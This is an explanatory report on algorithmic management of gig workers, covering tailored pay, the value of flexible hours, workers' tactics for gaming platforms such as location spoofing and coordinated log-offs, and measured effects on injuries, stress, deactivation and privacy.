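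The UK audit doesn't support the theory of tailored pay either. Drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose had slightly higher acceptance rates than those whose pay fell. That may be because drivers who accept more trips spend less time waiting. Less waiting raises pay per hour, which Binns and colleagues measured, but not pay per trip, which Kala measured.

The evidence on who gained from the change is also mixed. Binns and colleagues found that UK passengers paid more after it, but Kala estimates that in the American states fares fell by $2.88 a trip and drivers waited about 1.6 minutes less between trips. If fares fell by more than drivers' pay did, Uber kept less per trip, and passengers gained some of what drivers lost. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a separate American sample of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found an overall take rate of 30 per cent,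 which shows only how fares were divided on average.

Uber has the data to settle whether it sets pay individually for each driver. Its records of offers, including those drivers refused, would show whether it offered different drivers different pay for the same trip at nearly the same time.

### What tailored pay would do

Suppose five workers have reservation wages of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, and each can do one task worth 20 to the platform. If the platform has to offer everyone the same wage, it must choose between hiring more people and paying each of them less.

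| Wage offered | Workers hired | Platform's profit | Workers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 14 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| 18 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Tailored to each worker | 5 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The platform earns the most from a single wage of 14. It hires three workers and makes 6 on each, or 18 in total. The worker who would have accepted 10 gains 4, the one who would have accepted 12 gains 2, and the third breaks even. The other two decline the work, although each could do the task for less than it is worth.

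If the platform knows every reservation wage, it can offer each worker exactly that amount. All five accept, and profit rises by 12. Half of the increase is new value from the two additional tasks, which went undone at the single wage. The other half comes from paying the first two workers 6 less in total for the same work. The two new workers gain nothing, since their pay only matches what they could get elsewhere.

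Economists would call the tailored outcome efficient because every worthwhile task gets done. That is the main argument against banning tailored pay. Kala suggests taxing platforms' profits instead and sharing the proceeds with workers, while Dubal argues for a ban that workers cannot waive. In the example, either policy could leave workers better off than tailored pay does, but all five tasks would still get done only under the tax.

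A real platform would have to discover the reservation wages. Kala models this with two kinds of driver and two trips. Suppose one kind would drive for 10 and the other only for 18, and the fare is again 20. If the platform first offers a wage between the two, a driver who accepts must be the kind who would drive for 10, so the platform can offer 10 for the second trip. It offers 18 to a driver who refuses.

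If a driver willing to work for 10 a trip expects this, they will accept the first offer only if it makes up for the lower pay later. If the second trip matters half as much to them as the first, the 8 they would gain later by refusing is worth 4 now, so the first offer has to be at least 14. The same driver would take 10 both times if they thought only about the current trip. Workers therefore lose more from tailored pay when they don't know that their choices affect later offers.

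Competition would also limit tailoring. If a rival platform offered all five workers 19, none would accept less from the first.

### The value of choosing one's hours

Real drivers also receive the gain that tailoring takes away in this example, and it may be large. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) estimated how much Uber drivers earned above their reservation wages, and how much of that depended on choosing their own hours. They used records of about 197,000 American drivers from September 2015 to April 2016, when Uber still paid by time and distance.

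The method relies on the fact that a driver's reservation wage can change from hour to hour. If she works when she expects to earn $15 an hour but stays home when she expects $25, her time must have been worth more to her in the second case. A model used many such choices to estimate each driver's typical reservation wage at different times of the week and how much it varied unpredictably.

In the working-paper version, Chen and colleagues (2017) put drivers' gain at about 40 per cent of their pay, and at $154 a week for the median driver. If drivers had to commit to eight-hour shifts, as many taxi drivers do, the median gain would fall to about $19 and the median working week would shrink from 15 hours to 3. Even full-time drivers, who drove more than 37 hours a week, would lose about three-quarters of their gain under the same shifts.

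Mehmet disputes that he has this freedom. He told the TUC that "flexibility is a big hype", because he earns nothing unless he works when passengers want to travel. The model accounts for how earnings vary by hour, so it reflects some of that pressure. But it compares Uber with rigid schedules at the same pay, and many ordinary jobs allow some flexibility, such as a day off for illness.

Estimates from this sample probably overstate what flexibility is worth to workers in general, since people who value it highly are more likely to drive for Uber. Chen and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by the economists Mas and Pallais, in which applicants for call-centre jobs would on average give up little pay for flexible hours. Uber supplied the data for the Chen study. One author worked for the company and another was a former employee with stock options, although the agreement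 gave Uber no power to influence the findings.

These estimates predate dynamic pay, so they can't show that drivers still gain as much from flexibility, even though its high value is often used to argue for platform work. If the platform lowers each offer to the least a driver would accept, she can lose most of the benefit while keeping complete control over her hours.

Chen and colleagues also found that the unpredictable part of the median driver's reservation wage had a standard deviation of about $13 from one hour to the next. A platform might learn what a driver usually accepts, but it can't easily tell that her child is ill today or that she has an unexpected bill. If it cuts its offers too close to her usual minimum, she will refuse many of them, so it has to leave her some margin. An AI agent that negotiates by message could ask workers about their circumstances, and candid answers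 would make that margin easier to remove.

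## How do gig workers resist and game the system?

Resistance is any act by workers, alone or together, against a platform's control over them. The simplest form is refusing a low offer. Gaming is a narrower term for meeting the letter of a rule, or feeding the software false signals, to gain the system's rewards. A worker's tactics depend on what he can influence: a rule he knows, the location his phone reports, the formula that sets prices, or the rating a customer leaves.

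### Known rules

Two couriers for DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, noticed that when one courier declined a delivery, the app offered it to another for slightly more. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that in October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged couriers to reject any delivery that paid less than $7, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. The tactic requires no deception, only knowledge of how the app responds to a refusal. In a small market such as Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, where the two men lived, a few people could make a difference. If an AI agent raised its offer whenever nobody took a job, workers who noticed could use the same tactic.

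The group's forum grew to 40,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Drivers Game Algorithm to Increase Pay* (2021). One founder rejected about 99 per cent of job offers and still found enough work. Members said they had raised pay across the country, but nobody could reliably measure the effect, according to an extract from the same story on Slashdot.

DoorDash responded by discouraging refusals. Latu reports in *‘Just raise the base!’* that the app warned couriers to keep their acceptance rate above 70 per cent or lose their "Top Dasher" status. According to Doug H in *DoorDash can pause or end your Dash for low acceptance rates!* (updated 2026), it also began to pause a courier's session for five minutes after several refusals, and later to end the session. Couriers could start a new session with one tap, so this was mostly a nuisance.

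Working for several platforms lets a driver refuse offers without sitting idle. For *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), Cameron interviewed 63 North American ride-hailing drivers and found that 24 used at least two apps. Some kept several open and took the first ride that came. Bonuses discourage this. One driver described a bonus of $80 to $100 for completing a set number of rides, which is harder to do if he splits his time between companies.

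### Location signals

Gojek, an Indonesian ride and delivery company, assigned orders to drivers near the pick-up point. At a busy McDonald's in Jakarta, a dozen or so drivers would wait in the car park while others sheltered nearby and used unofficial apps to fake their location, so that they appeared to be in the middle of the car park. Vice's *Delivery Drivers Are Using Grey Market Apps*, which draws on the researcher Rida Qadri's fieldwork, reports that some of these apps had more than 500,000 downloads. Drivers call them *tuyul*, after a spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals for its master.

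The drivers had practical reasons to fake their location. They often couldn't wait outside malls or on the roadside, and at one railway station the queue of motorbikes sometimes filled the road. A driver waiting under a shelter could still collect the food quickly, so the false location did the customer little harm. Other drivers used the same apps to report deliveries they had never made.

Gojek improved its detection of these apps and threatened their users with permanent suspension. By March 2020 it had suspended 120 drivers in Singapore and hundreds in Indonesia for using modified apps, according to *Gojek SHIELD provides solutions for a safer and more reliable user experience* (2020), a promotional article in The Jakarta Post. Grab, its main rival, blocked drivers until they deleted any fake-location app (Tempo's *Grab Indonesia Launches `Anti Tuyul` Feature*).

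Gojek also copied some of the unofficial apps' features. It added automatic order acceptance and briefly let drivers filter orders, but drivers say it ended this after too many of them used the filter. One prominent driver proposed that Gojek let drivers set their position anywhere within a kilometre of their real location, which would meet their need for somewhere to wait while making fake trips harder.

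In 2020, drivers for Amazon's delivery service in the Chicago suburbs hung phones in trees. The Star's *Amazon drivers are hanging smartphones in trees to get more work* (2020) explains that someone placed several phones close to a delivery station or a Whole Foods store, and participating drivers synced their own phones with them and waited nearby. The phones' location and software that constantly monitored Amazon's dispatch system gave these drivers a split-second lead over others in claiming routes. Fortune (2020) reported that the routes paid $18 an hour and took two to four hours.

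The phones later disappeared, and drivers miles from the shops said they were getting more routes, according to Engadget. Amazon had apparently made proximity less important, which removes the reward for faking a location, whereas Gojek had to keep catching people who did it. But proximity helps a platform find someone who can arrive quickly, so ignoring it may slow deliveries.

### The pricing formula

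Drivers can trigger surge pricing by going offline together. In 2019, 120 to 150 drivers would gather in a car park at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, and several times a night nearly all of them switched off their apps for a minute or two (WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*). One driver said they did this five minutes before a plane landed and went back online when the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn, 2019, *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*). Lyft warned that it could deactivate drivers for this. Uber said the practice was not widespread and that it had technical safeguards.

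For *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues modelled when this tactic pays. In their simplest version, two drivers compete for an average of *D* customers, where *D* lies between 1 and 2. If *S* drivers are online and *S* is less than *D*, the fare is the base price plus the maximum surge multiplied by (*D* − *S*)/*D*. A driver who has gone offline can come back fast enough to collect the higher fare, but only if a customer remains. With an invented base price of $10 and a maximum surge of $9, a driver can expect to earn:

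| Average customers | Both stay online | You stay on, the other goes off | You go off, the other stays on | Both go off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $10.00 | $0 | $9.50 |
| 1.5 | $7.50 | $13.00 | $6.50 | $14.25 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $14.00 | $11.20 | $17.10 |

With one customer, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both logged off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to log off would collapse. With an average of 1.5 customers, a driver earns more by logging off only if the other does the same, so the drivers need to trust each other. A crowded car park helps because they can see one another. With an average of 1.8 customers, each driver earns more by logging off whatever the other does.

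Schröder and colleagues also collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas in May and June 2019. At Reagan National Airport, fares spiked repeatedly in the evening without any matching change in the passenger capacity of arriving planes. Prices followed a similar pattern in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and New York. The researchers think drivers coordinating log-offs probably caused the spikes, but the data don't include the number of drivers online, and a pricing algorithm that overreacts to small changes could produce similar spikes.

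Surge fares were capped after the reports from Reagan National. Schröder and colleagues consider caps ineffective and recommend giving passengers alternatives, such as shared rides and better public transport. If passengers can easily switch to these, drivers who log off are more likely to find no customers when they log back in.

### The customer's rating

Platforms rely on customers to judge work that the platforms can't see. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman (2022) studied how workers exploit this on a ride-hailing platform and a freelance marketplace, which they call RideHail and FindWork. Cameron and Rahman worked on the platforms, used them as customers, interviewed people on both, and read 200 anonymised records of messages between freelancers and clients. They argue that workers have the most room to resist before a task begins, when customers can't yet rate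 them, and less at each later stage.

Before a trip, drivers phoned passengers, pretending to check a name or location, and cancelled if the passenger sounded hostile. Drivers could be penalized for cancelling, so some persuaded passengers to cancel instead. At airports, drivers whose passengers cancelled stayed at the front of the queue, and they could repeat this until they got a trip they liked. On FindWork, one freelancer would not start a project until the client promised five stars, and another offered a low bid in return for a perfect rating.

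Once work had begun, tactics needed the customer's cooperation. A developer building a computer game waited until the client was happy, then suggested closing the contract and opening a new one for the remaining work, so that one job would produce two ratings. Another developer, who had failed to finish a phone app, refunded eight hours' pay and withheld the source code until the client gave him a perfect score. Some drivers cancelled trips just before the destination because passengers couldn't rate cancelled trips. These drivers gave up part of the fare, and the platform's insurance did not cover the last stretch.

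Workers had few ways to resist after a task ended. Some drivers who expected a one-star rating gave the passenger one star too, because they believed the company would then discount both ratings. Cameron and Rahman had no access to the algorithm, so they could not check whether this worked. Other drivers filed disputes, sometimes with dashcam footage, but expected to lose.

Platform control and worker resistance shape each other. The platform saves money by letting customers evaluate workers, but customers have little reason to rate accurately and seldom know what a rating does. Workers take advantage of this, and the platform loses commission on cancelled jobs and spends time on new matches and disputes. It can then tighten its control. When people exchanged contact details before a project, FindWork began reminding them not to move their conversations off the platform, but it did not punish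 those who did. Cameron and Rahman suggest that platforms hold back partly because close control would make independent contractors look like employees. The freelance marketplace in Rahman's earlier study went further and replaced its star ratings with a secret score.

The study shows that workers use these tactics, but not how common the tactics are or how often they succeed. Many of these tactics depended on the platform not acting on what workers wrote to customers. A language model could read every message, so requests for five stars would be harder to hide from an AI agent than from FindWork.

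### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Suppose a platform records the share of parcels that couriers mark as delivered on time. At first the records accurately show that Ana delivers 90 per cent on time and Ben 70 per cent. The platform then offers £40 a week to anyone who reaches 90 per cent.

Ben could reach the target by riding faster and longer, or by tapping "delivered" early on a fifth of his parcels. The extra effort would be as bad for him as losing £60, and the trouble of tapping early is only as bad as losing £5, so he taps early. Ana learns the trick and works a little less hard.

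| | Recorded before | Actual before | Recorded after | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 90% | 75% |

The recorded average has risen by 10 points while the service has got worse by 5, and the platform can no longer tell the two couriers apart. The platform could try to catch them. If deactivation would cost Ben £1,000 in lost income, and he gains £35 each week he gets away with cheating, then cheating stops paying once the weekly chance of detection exceeds 3.5 per cent. But detection only makes the measure accurate again. It doesn't improve the service, because Ben still won't ride faster for £40 when it costs him £60.

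Gojek had a similar problem with its bonuses. Motorbike drivers earned 200,000 rupiah for collecting 30 points from customers' orders, and car drivers earned 400,000 for 21 points. In July 2019, police arrested eight people on suspicion of creating fake orders to collect points, which could earn them about 3 million rupiah ($215) a day (The Jakarta Post, *Go-Jek prosecutes partners creating fake orders*, 2019). *Data Justice Stories* (2022) reports that after companies abruptly cut incentives in India and Nigeria, drivers used extra phones and SIM cards to order rides for one another to reach their daily quotas.

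### Games that keep drivers working

Trying to beat the app can also keep people at work. Cameron found that drivers turned the job into one of two games. In the relational game, they tried to please passengers with conversation, water or snacks, and judged their success by their ratings. In the efficiency game, they tried to earn the most money in the least time. They refused detours to drive-through restaurants, kept their own accounts, and sometimes tried to manipulate the matching algorithm. Drivers who played the relational game tended to see the company as a partner, while those who played the efficiency game tended to see it as an opponent, but both groups put effort into winning.

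In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), Cameron argues that following the algorithm and gaming it both lead workers to consent to being managed by it. Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver might complete a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Each small choice gives the driver a real but limited sense of control. A driver who declines several rides in the hope of surge pricing stays online while he waits, and having drivers online is one of the company's main aims.

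Cameron's findings are better evidence about effort during a shift than about loyalty. Cameron cites estimates that 40 to 70 per cent of ride-hailing drivers leave each year, and does not claim that the games produce long-term commitment. One driver who had called himself a partner of the company left soon after it suspended him over a dubious complaint and then reinstated him. Interviews also can't show whether drivers who game the app work longer than they otherwise would. Comparing drivers' hours before and after a platform closes a loophole would test this better.

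### Strikes, forums and workers' own tools

Covert tactics can improve one worker's shift but rarely change the rules for all workers. On 8 May 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers around the world switched off their apps for all or part of the day to protest low pay and their lack of employee status. The strike brought publicity two days before Uber's shares began trading, but no quick concession on pay. The following week, a drivers' group told Youn that its demand for a living wage was "still unanswered".

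A local protest in India achieved more. The food-delivery company Zomato had widened the radius within which couriers had to accept orders from 10 kilometres to 40, which drew them further from home. After couriers in Bengaluru protested, Zomato reversed the change, but only for people who had worked there for more than three years, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. This gave senior couriers less reason to support their newer colleagues, who still had to work within the wider radius.

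American gig workers also face a legal obstacle to organising. Most are classed as independent contractors, so courts can treat workers who make joint demands on pay as an illegal cartel, whereas employees have a protected right to organise. *Designing Individualized Policy and Technology Interventions to Improve Gig Work Conditions* (2023) identifies this as the main legal barrier to collective bargaining, and also cites fear of retaliation and apps that keep workers apart.

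Forums and informal networks have been more useful for sharing knowledge than for bargaining. In Jakarta, drivers with technical skills became known as "IT of the road" and fixed other drivers' phones for a small fee. Many of the unofficial apps grew out of this work. Emma McDaid, who studied Uber drivers for her doctorate, attended coffee meetings and found that drivers' networks offered support and spread tactics (UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management*).

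Workers and researchers have also built tools to obtain information that platforms withhold. The researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created Turkopticon, which lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the clients who post tasks. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) found that clients with good ratings effectively paid 40 per cent more for a worker's time, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. The ratings therefore helped workers find better clients, although this does not show that bad clients improved.

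After Shipt, an American grocery-delivery company, introduced an undisclosed pay formula, a worker named Willy Solis and a researcher at MIT developed the Shipt calculator to track the change in pay. In 2020, workers sent it screenshots of their earnings. About 40 per cent of the roughly 200 participants were earning less than under the old formula. No single worker could have established this from their own receipts, but the tool could not make Shipt change the formula.

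*FareShare* (2025) describes a tool that helps labour organisers calculate a deactivated driver's lost wages. The tool has a more direct use because some American jurisdictions legally protect drivers from unfair deactivation. The UK pay audit by Binns and colleagues also depended on the law, because it relied on drivers' right to their own data.

### What makes gaming possible, and what limits it

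Most successful gaming relied on rules that stayed the same long enough for workers to learn them. Uber changes its app often. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* draws on 275 sets of release notes from October 2016 to September 2023, about three a month. But an update need not change the basic incentives, and prices still surge when drivers are scarce. Repetition also helped the drivers at Reagan National, who could try the same tactic several times a night and see at once whether it had worked. Workers shared the methods they found through forums and messaging groups. Drivers could not talk the dispatch software into an exception, but people can try to persuade an AI manager that holds conversations.

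Deactivation is the most obvious limit on gaming the system, because a worker who depends on one platform risks losing his income for a small gain. Many drivers also have nobody to coordinate with. When Cameron asked one driver whether he ever saw others, he said he saw their car icons in the passenger app. Groups can therefore game the system most easily in places such as airports and stations, where drivers wait together. Even there, drivers compete for the same work, and anyone who stays online during a log-off or accepts the $4 delivery that others have refused can profit from the others' restraint.

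### Who else pays

Gaming the system often hurts other workers. Ignasius Yoesrandewanto, a Gojek motorbike driver, once received a fake order to deliver a locomotive. He had to complete at least 60 per cent of his bookings to get the full daily bonus, and each fake order he cancelled lowered his completion rate, he explained in the South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?*. In a survey by an Indonesian research institute, more than 80 per cent of drivers said they received fake orders every week, and 61 per cent said they knew a driver who had committed fraud. Many drivers may know the same cheat, so the 61 per cent figure doesn't measure how many cheated.

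The phones in the trees gave some Amazon drivers routes that would otherwise have gone to others, and drivers without them complained to the company. Amazon said it would investigate but would not tell them the result, according to SupplyChainBrain. A prominent group of Jakarta drivers similarly said that location apps help people with a real problem but put those who follow the rules at a disadvantage.

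These tactics also harm customers. Passengers at Reagan National paid surge prices that drivers had created, and RideHail passengers who agreed to a driver's request to cancel could be charged a fee. Clients on FindWork saw several perfect ratings that all came from one satisfied customer, which made it harder for honest newcomers to compete.

Refusing low offers is different because it deceives nobody, although customers may wait longer for their food. Countermeasures can also help workers who don't cheat. After Gojek and Grab tightened their security, Yoesrandewanto said he received fewer fake orders.

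## What harms and benefits have been measured?

Delivery deadlines, sudden suspensions and constant tracking can harm workers in ways their pay doesn't show. Researchers have measured how common several of these harms are among gig workers. They have seldom compared gig workers with people who do the same job under a human manager, so it is often unclear how much of the harm the software causes.

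### Injuries and road accidents

Some of the most detailed injury figures come from New York City, where officials surveyed food couriers in mid-2022. *A Price Too High* (Laskaris, Hussein and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,650 responses. About 22 per cent of respondents had been injured while working for the apps, counting only injuries that made them miss work, lose consciousness or get medical care, or that came from an assault. About 21 per cent reported an assault, with or without injury. The city also estimated that couriers on two wheels died on the job at a rate of 36 per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 7 in construction, historically the city's deadliest industry.

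Injuries were more common among people whose main or only job was delivery (27.6 per cent) than among those who did it on the side (10.3 per cent). The gap narrowed with each adjustment the researchers made for other differences between the two groups.

| Differences taken into account | Injuries in main-job couriers relative to side-job couriers |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times |
| Age, gender, ethnicity, English and time in the job | 2.4 times |
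| All of these, plus type of vehicle | 2.0 times |
| All of these, plus weekly hours | 1.6 times |

Much of the original gap therefore reflects longer hours and the use of e-bikes and mopeds, whose riders reported more than twice as many injuries as car drivers. The rest may come from needing the money, which could lead people to ride faster or take riskier trips. But everyone in the survey worked for an app, so this comparison can show that depending on the work makes it more dangerous, though not that the software does. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because couriers who had been hurt may have been more eager to respond. The city invited about 122,500 workers and gave the safety questions to a random third or so of those who responded, and only 2,150 completed them.

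A smaller survey found a similar injury rate. In Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), about a quarter of 127 platform workers in Texas reported work-related injuries, and over a third had been in at least one car accident while working. The sample was not random, and Human Rights Watch warns against generalising from it.

Research in China has found that road accidents increased in cities after delivery apps arrived. *Online on-demand delivery services of food and alcohol*, a review of public health research, cites a study of 18 cities in which the apps' arrival coincided with an average of 611 more road incidents and 51 more deaths per city each year. *Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) compares the change in accidents in cities that the country's largest delivery platform had entered with the change in cities it had not yet reached, and finds that accidents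 rose after entry. This design rules out the explanation that the platform chose cities that were always dangerous. However, a new app brings more riders and trips as well as tight deadlines, and the extra traffic alone would cause some extra accidents.

In the accounts analysed for *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, many Chinese riders blamed deadlines for their traffic violations, saying they would stop breaking the rules if they had enough time for each delivery. Evidence from Australia points against this explanation. Researchers at QUT (2022), a university in Brisbane, observed 2,274 delivery cyclists and 1,127 private ones. About 24 per cent of all the riders who met a red light did not stop, and the rate was similar for both groups. Delivery riders could still have more accidents than private cyclists because they spend more hours on the road.

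Delivery deadlines were dangerous before algorithms set them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Fining drivers hasn’t worked. A model suggests penalizing the delivery app companies* recalls fatal collisions linked to Domino's promise to deliver pizza within 30 minutes. It also describes a working paper that argues governments should fine platforms instead of drivers, because a driver may see a traffic fine as small compared with the penalty for a late delivery.

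A change in China may help separate the effects of deadlines from those of other causes. Until recently, delivery apps there kept the clock running while riders waited at traffic lights, and penalized them for late orders. In August 2026, three platforms announced that they would extend deadlines by the time riders spend at red lights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). One platform, Meituan, expects to cover over a million riders by the end of the year.

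Suppose a rider earns 5 yuan an order and spends 30 minutes on each, including 3 minutes at red lights. In a ten-hour day he completes 20 orders and earns 100 yuan. If he runs every light, he has time for 22 orders and earns 110. If the clock pauses at red lights, he no longer risks a penalty by stopping, but he still earns 10 yuan a day less than if he ran them. If riders in the pilot cities start to obey the lights, the deadlines were probably the main reason they ran them, but if little changes, pay per order is more likely the cause. Cities are getting the new timer at different times, so researchers could compare those that have it with those that don't yet.

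### Stress and physical health

The clearest figures on stress come from logistics. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* compares drivers and warehouse workers who are managed by software to different degrees. The ratios below are relative to workers with little or no algorithmic management and are adjusted for other differences.

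| Problem reported | Moderate exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 1.50 times | 2.12 times |
| Occupational accidents | 1.48 times | 1.92 times |
| Muscle, bone or joint pain | 1.21 times | 1.54 times |

All three problems become more common as exposure rises. This could be because the software causes them, or because companies use the most software in jobs that were already the most demanding. Adjusting for other differences between workers reduced the ratio for distress under high exposure from 2.75 to 2.12, and differences the researchers didn't measure could explain more of it. The adjusted ratio is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with values from about 1.5 to 3. Because the study surveyed people only once, it can't show whether the distress came before or after the software.

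*The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* suggests that the harm might arise from frustration at losing autonomy and anxiety about being replaced by AI. Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026) report signs that algorithmic management has an effect beyond that of well-known sources of stress at work, in *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*.

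Some research finds benefits. *Looking at both sides of algorithmic control and employee well-being* (Zhang, Ling and Yang, 2026) cites research in which algorithmic control improved well-being because workers thought it treated them more fairly. *Synthesizing the Ambivalent Effects of Algorithmic Management on Workers’ Well-Being* (Abramova and Voronin, 2025), a literature review, describes the effects as mixed. Workers may well find software that assigns orders by a visible rule fairer than a dispatcher with favourites, but software that tightens deadlines adds stress. A study that gives each worker a single score for "algorithmic management" would average these effects.

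### Insecurity from deactivation

Of the 127 Texas workers Human Rights Watch surveyed, 65 said they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, and 40 had experienced it at least once. Most of those 40 said the platform had given them no explanation or an inadequate one. Nearly half said the platform had eventually cleared them of wrongdoing, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate.

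The Chicago figures described earlier seem to contradict this, because fewer than 4 per cent of removed drivers there got their accounts back. The two sources probably count different things. The Texas survey includes temporary suspensions, and people who had returned to work may have been easier to reach than those who had lost their accounts for good. Neither figure is an error rate, which independent reviewers could measure only by examining a random sample of deactivations, including those nobody appealed.

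Online freelancers face similar sanctions. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) describes a survey by two European Union agencies, with almost 4,000 responses from online platform workers in 15 countries. Between 20 and 27 per cent, depending on the group, worked through platforms that immediately suspend or dismiss people whose performance falls below a threshold. Over 40 per cent worked through platforms that warn people first, and about a third faced no such sanctions.

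These surveys show that many workers face the threat of deactivation, but they don't measure how it affects them. Employees also fear dismissal, and neither survey asked a comparable group of employees the same questions. Following workers before and after a suspension would show how much income they lose, how quickly they find other work and whether their health suffers.

### Loss of privacy

In the European survey, 78 per cent of online platform workers said software tracked their time, 67 per cent that it monitored their messages, and 53 per cent that it recorded their screens or keystrokes. Most employees in the European Union face much lighter monitoring. The survey did not measure how much workers mind being tracked.

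One way to measure how much workers dislike monitoring is to ask how much extra pay they would want to accept it. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* reports experiments on two platforms for small online tasks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wanted an extra $1.80 an hour, about 38 per cent of their average hourly pay, and workers on Prolific wanted $1.60, about 29 per cent.

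The experiments also tested two common remedies. Telling workers about the monitoring policy made them more willing to accept it, but only when the platform collected little information. Letting workers remove sensitive information did not significantly reduce their concerns about intensive monitoring. If an AI agent records everything a worker does, collecting less data would therefore reassure workers more than a clear privacy notice would.

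Monitoring may also affect how workers behave. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 European online workers three times. Those who felt more closely watched trusted the platform less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. These attitudes influenced whether they intended to comply or resist. The loss of trust was greater among workers who felt the platform took their data out of context. For example, a time log might show a 20-minute gap but not that the worker spent it reading the client's instructions.

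### Isolation

Isolation has the least numerical evidence. For *Good gig, bad gig*, Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019) interviewed 107 online freelancers in six countries and surveyed 679 across Southeast Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. They found that the work could be lonely and exhausting, with irregular hours. But most of these freelancers would have worked alone at a computer whoever managed them, and the study did not compare them with remote workers who had human managers. Software may add to the isolation by replacing a supervisor or colleagues the worker could have talked to, but no one has quantified that effect.

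### Autonomy, access to work and fairness

Wood and colleagues also found that the same freelancers had a lot of autonomy. The platforms controlled them mainly through ratings given after each job, which left them free to decide how and when to do the work. But control through ratings can also lead to exhaustion. A freelancer who can work at any hour may feel unable to refuse a client who wants something done overnight, because she would get less work after a bad rating.

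More recent data suggest that many online workers have less freedom than this. Eurofound sorted its survey respondents into four groups. About 43 per cent worked under close surveillance, rankings and sanctions, with little choice of tasks. Almost a third also had little choice of tasks but faced less surveillance. The remaining 28 per cent could choose their tasks, but half of them were intensively monitored once they started. Skilled workers had no more freedom than others. More than half of the software developers and technology consultants were in the most tightly controlled group. The survey covered European workers and the interviews covered Asian and African ones, so the difference doesn't prove that control has increased since 2019.

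Monitoring can also help newcomers find work. Clients on freelance marketplaces tend to hire people with good ratings, which a newcomer can't earn without being hired. Liang, Hong and Gu (2025), in *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms*, studied a marketplace that introduced monitoring for hourly projects but not for fixed-price ones. They compared 3,118 hourly projects with 9,344 fixed-price projects, before and after the change. Monitoring increased bids on hourly projects by 27.8 per cent, and most of the extra bids came from workers with no reputation on the platform. Clients' preference for experienced workers weakened, and the researchers found no significant fall in completion rates or reviews.

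This is consistent with the experiments in which workers wanted more pay to accept monitoring. In an example with invented numbers, a newcomer would work for $8 an hour unmonitored or $9.80 monitored. A client who can't check her work offers only $7, so she declines. If he can monitor her, he offers $11, and she accepts. She still values her lost privacy at $1.80 an hour, but without monitoring she would not have the job. An experienced freelancer whom clients already trust gains nothing from monitoring and now has more competitors.

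The clients' labour costs also fell by 19.5 per cent on average. Newcomers gained access to work, but clients received much of the benefit through lower prices, and some established workers were probably worse off.

App work may also be open to people whom other employers turn away. In the New York survey, 27 per cent of couriers answered in a language other than English, and two-thirds of couriers depended on delivery as their main or only job. This is consistent with easier entry, but the survey did not cover what other work they could have found. Couriers who answered in another language were about 1.7 times as likely to report an assault as those who answered in English, after adjustment for other differences, so the people with most to gain from easy entry may face more danger.

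Another possible benefit is avoiding a prejudiced supervisor. A driver's accent doesn't directly affect dispatch software, but the software may rely on ratings from customers who hear it. Among the Texas workers, 34 of 127 reported racial discrimination while working. A direct test of the benefit would compare how the same workers fare under human dispatchers and under software, but most research has instead asked people for their opinions, which are mostly unfavourable. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, combined 73 samples with 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower perceived fairness and trust. This doesn't settle whether workers benefit, because a decision can seem unfair and still be less biased than a manager's.

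In the monitoring experiments, women were more willing than men to accept monitored jobs, partly because they thought a record of their work would help ensure they got paid.

### Separating the software from the contract

Gig workers usually have low pay, no employment contract and few alternatives as well as an algorithmic manager. Suppose that the true number of injuries per 100 couriers each year is as follows:

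| | Paid by the hour | Paid per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Human dispatcher | 4 | 8 |
| Software | 5 | 9 |

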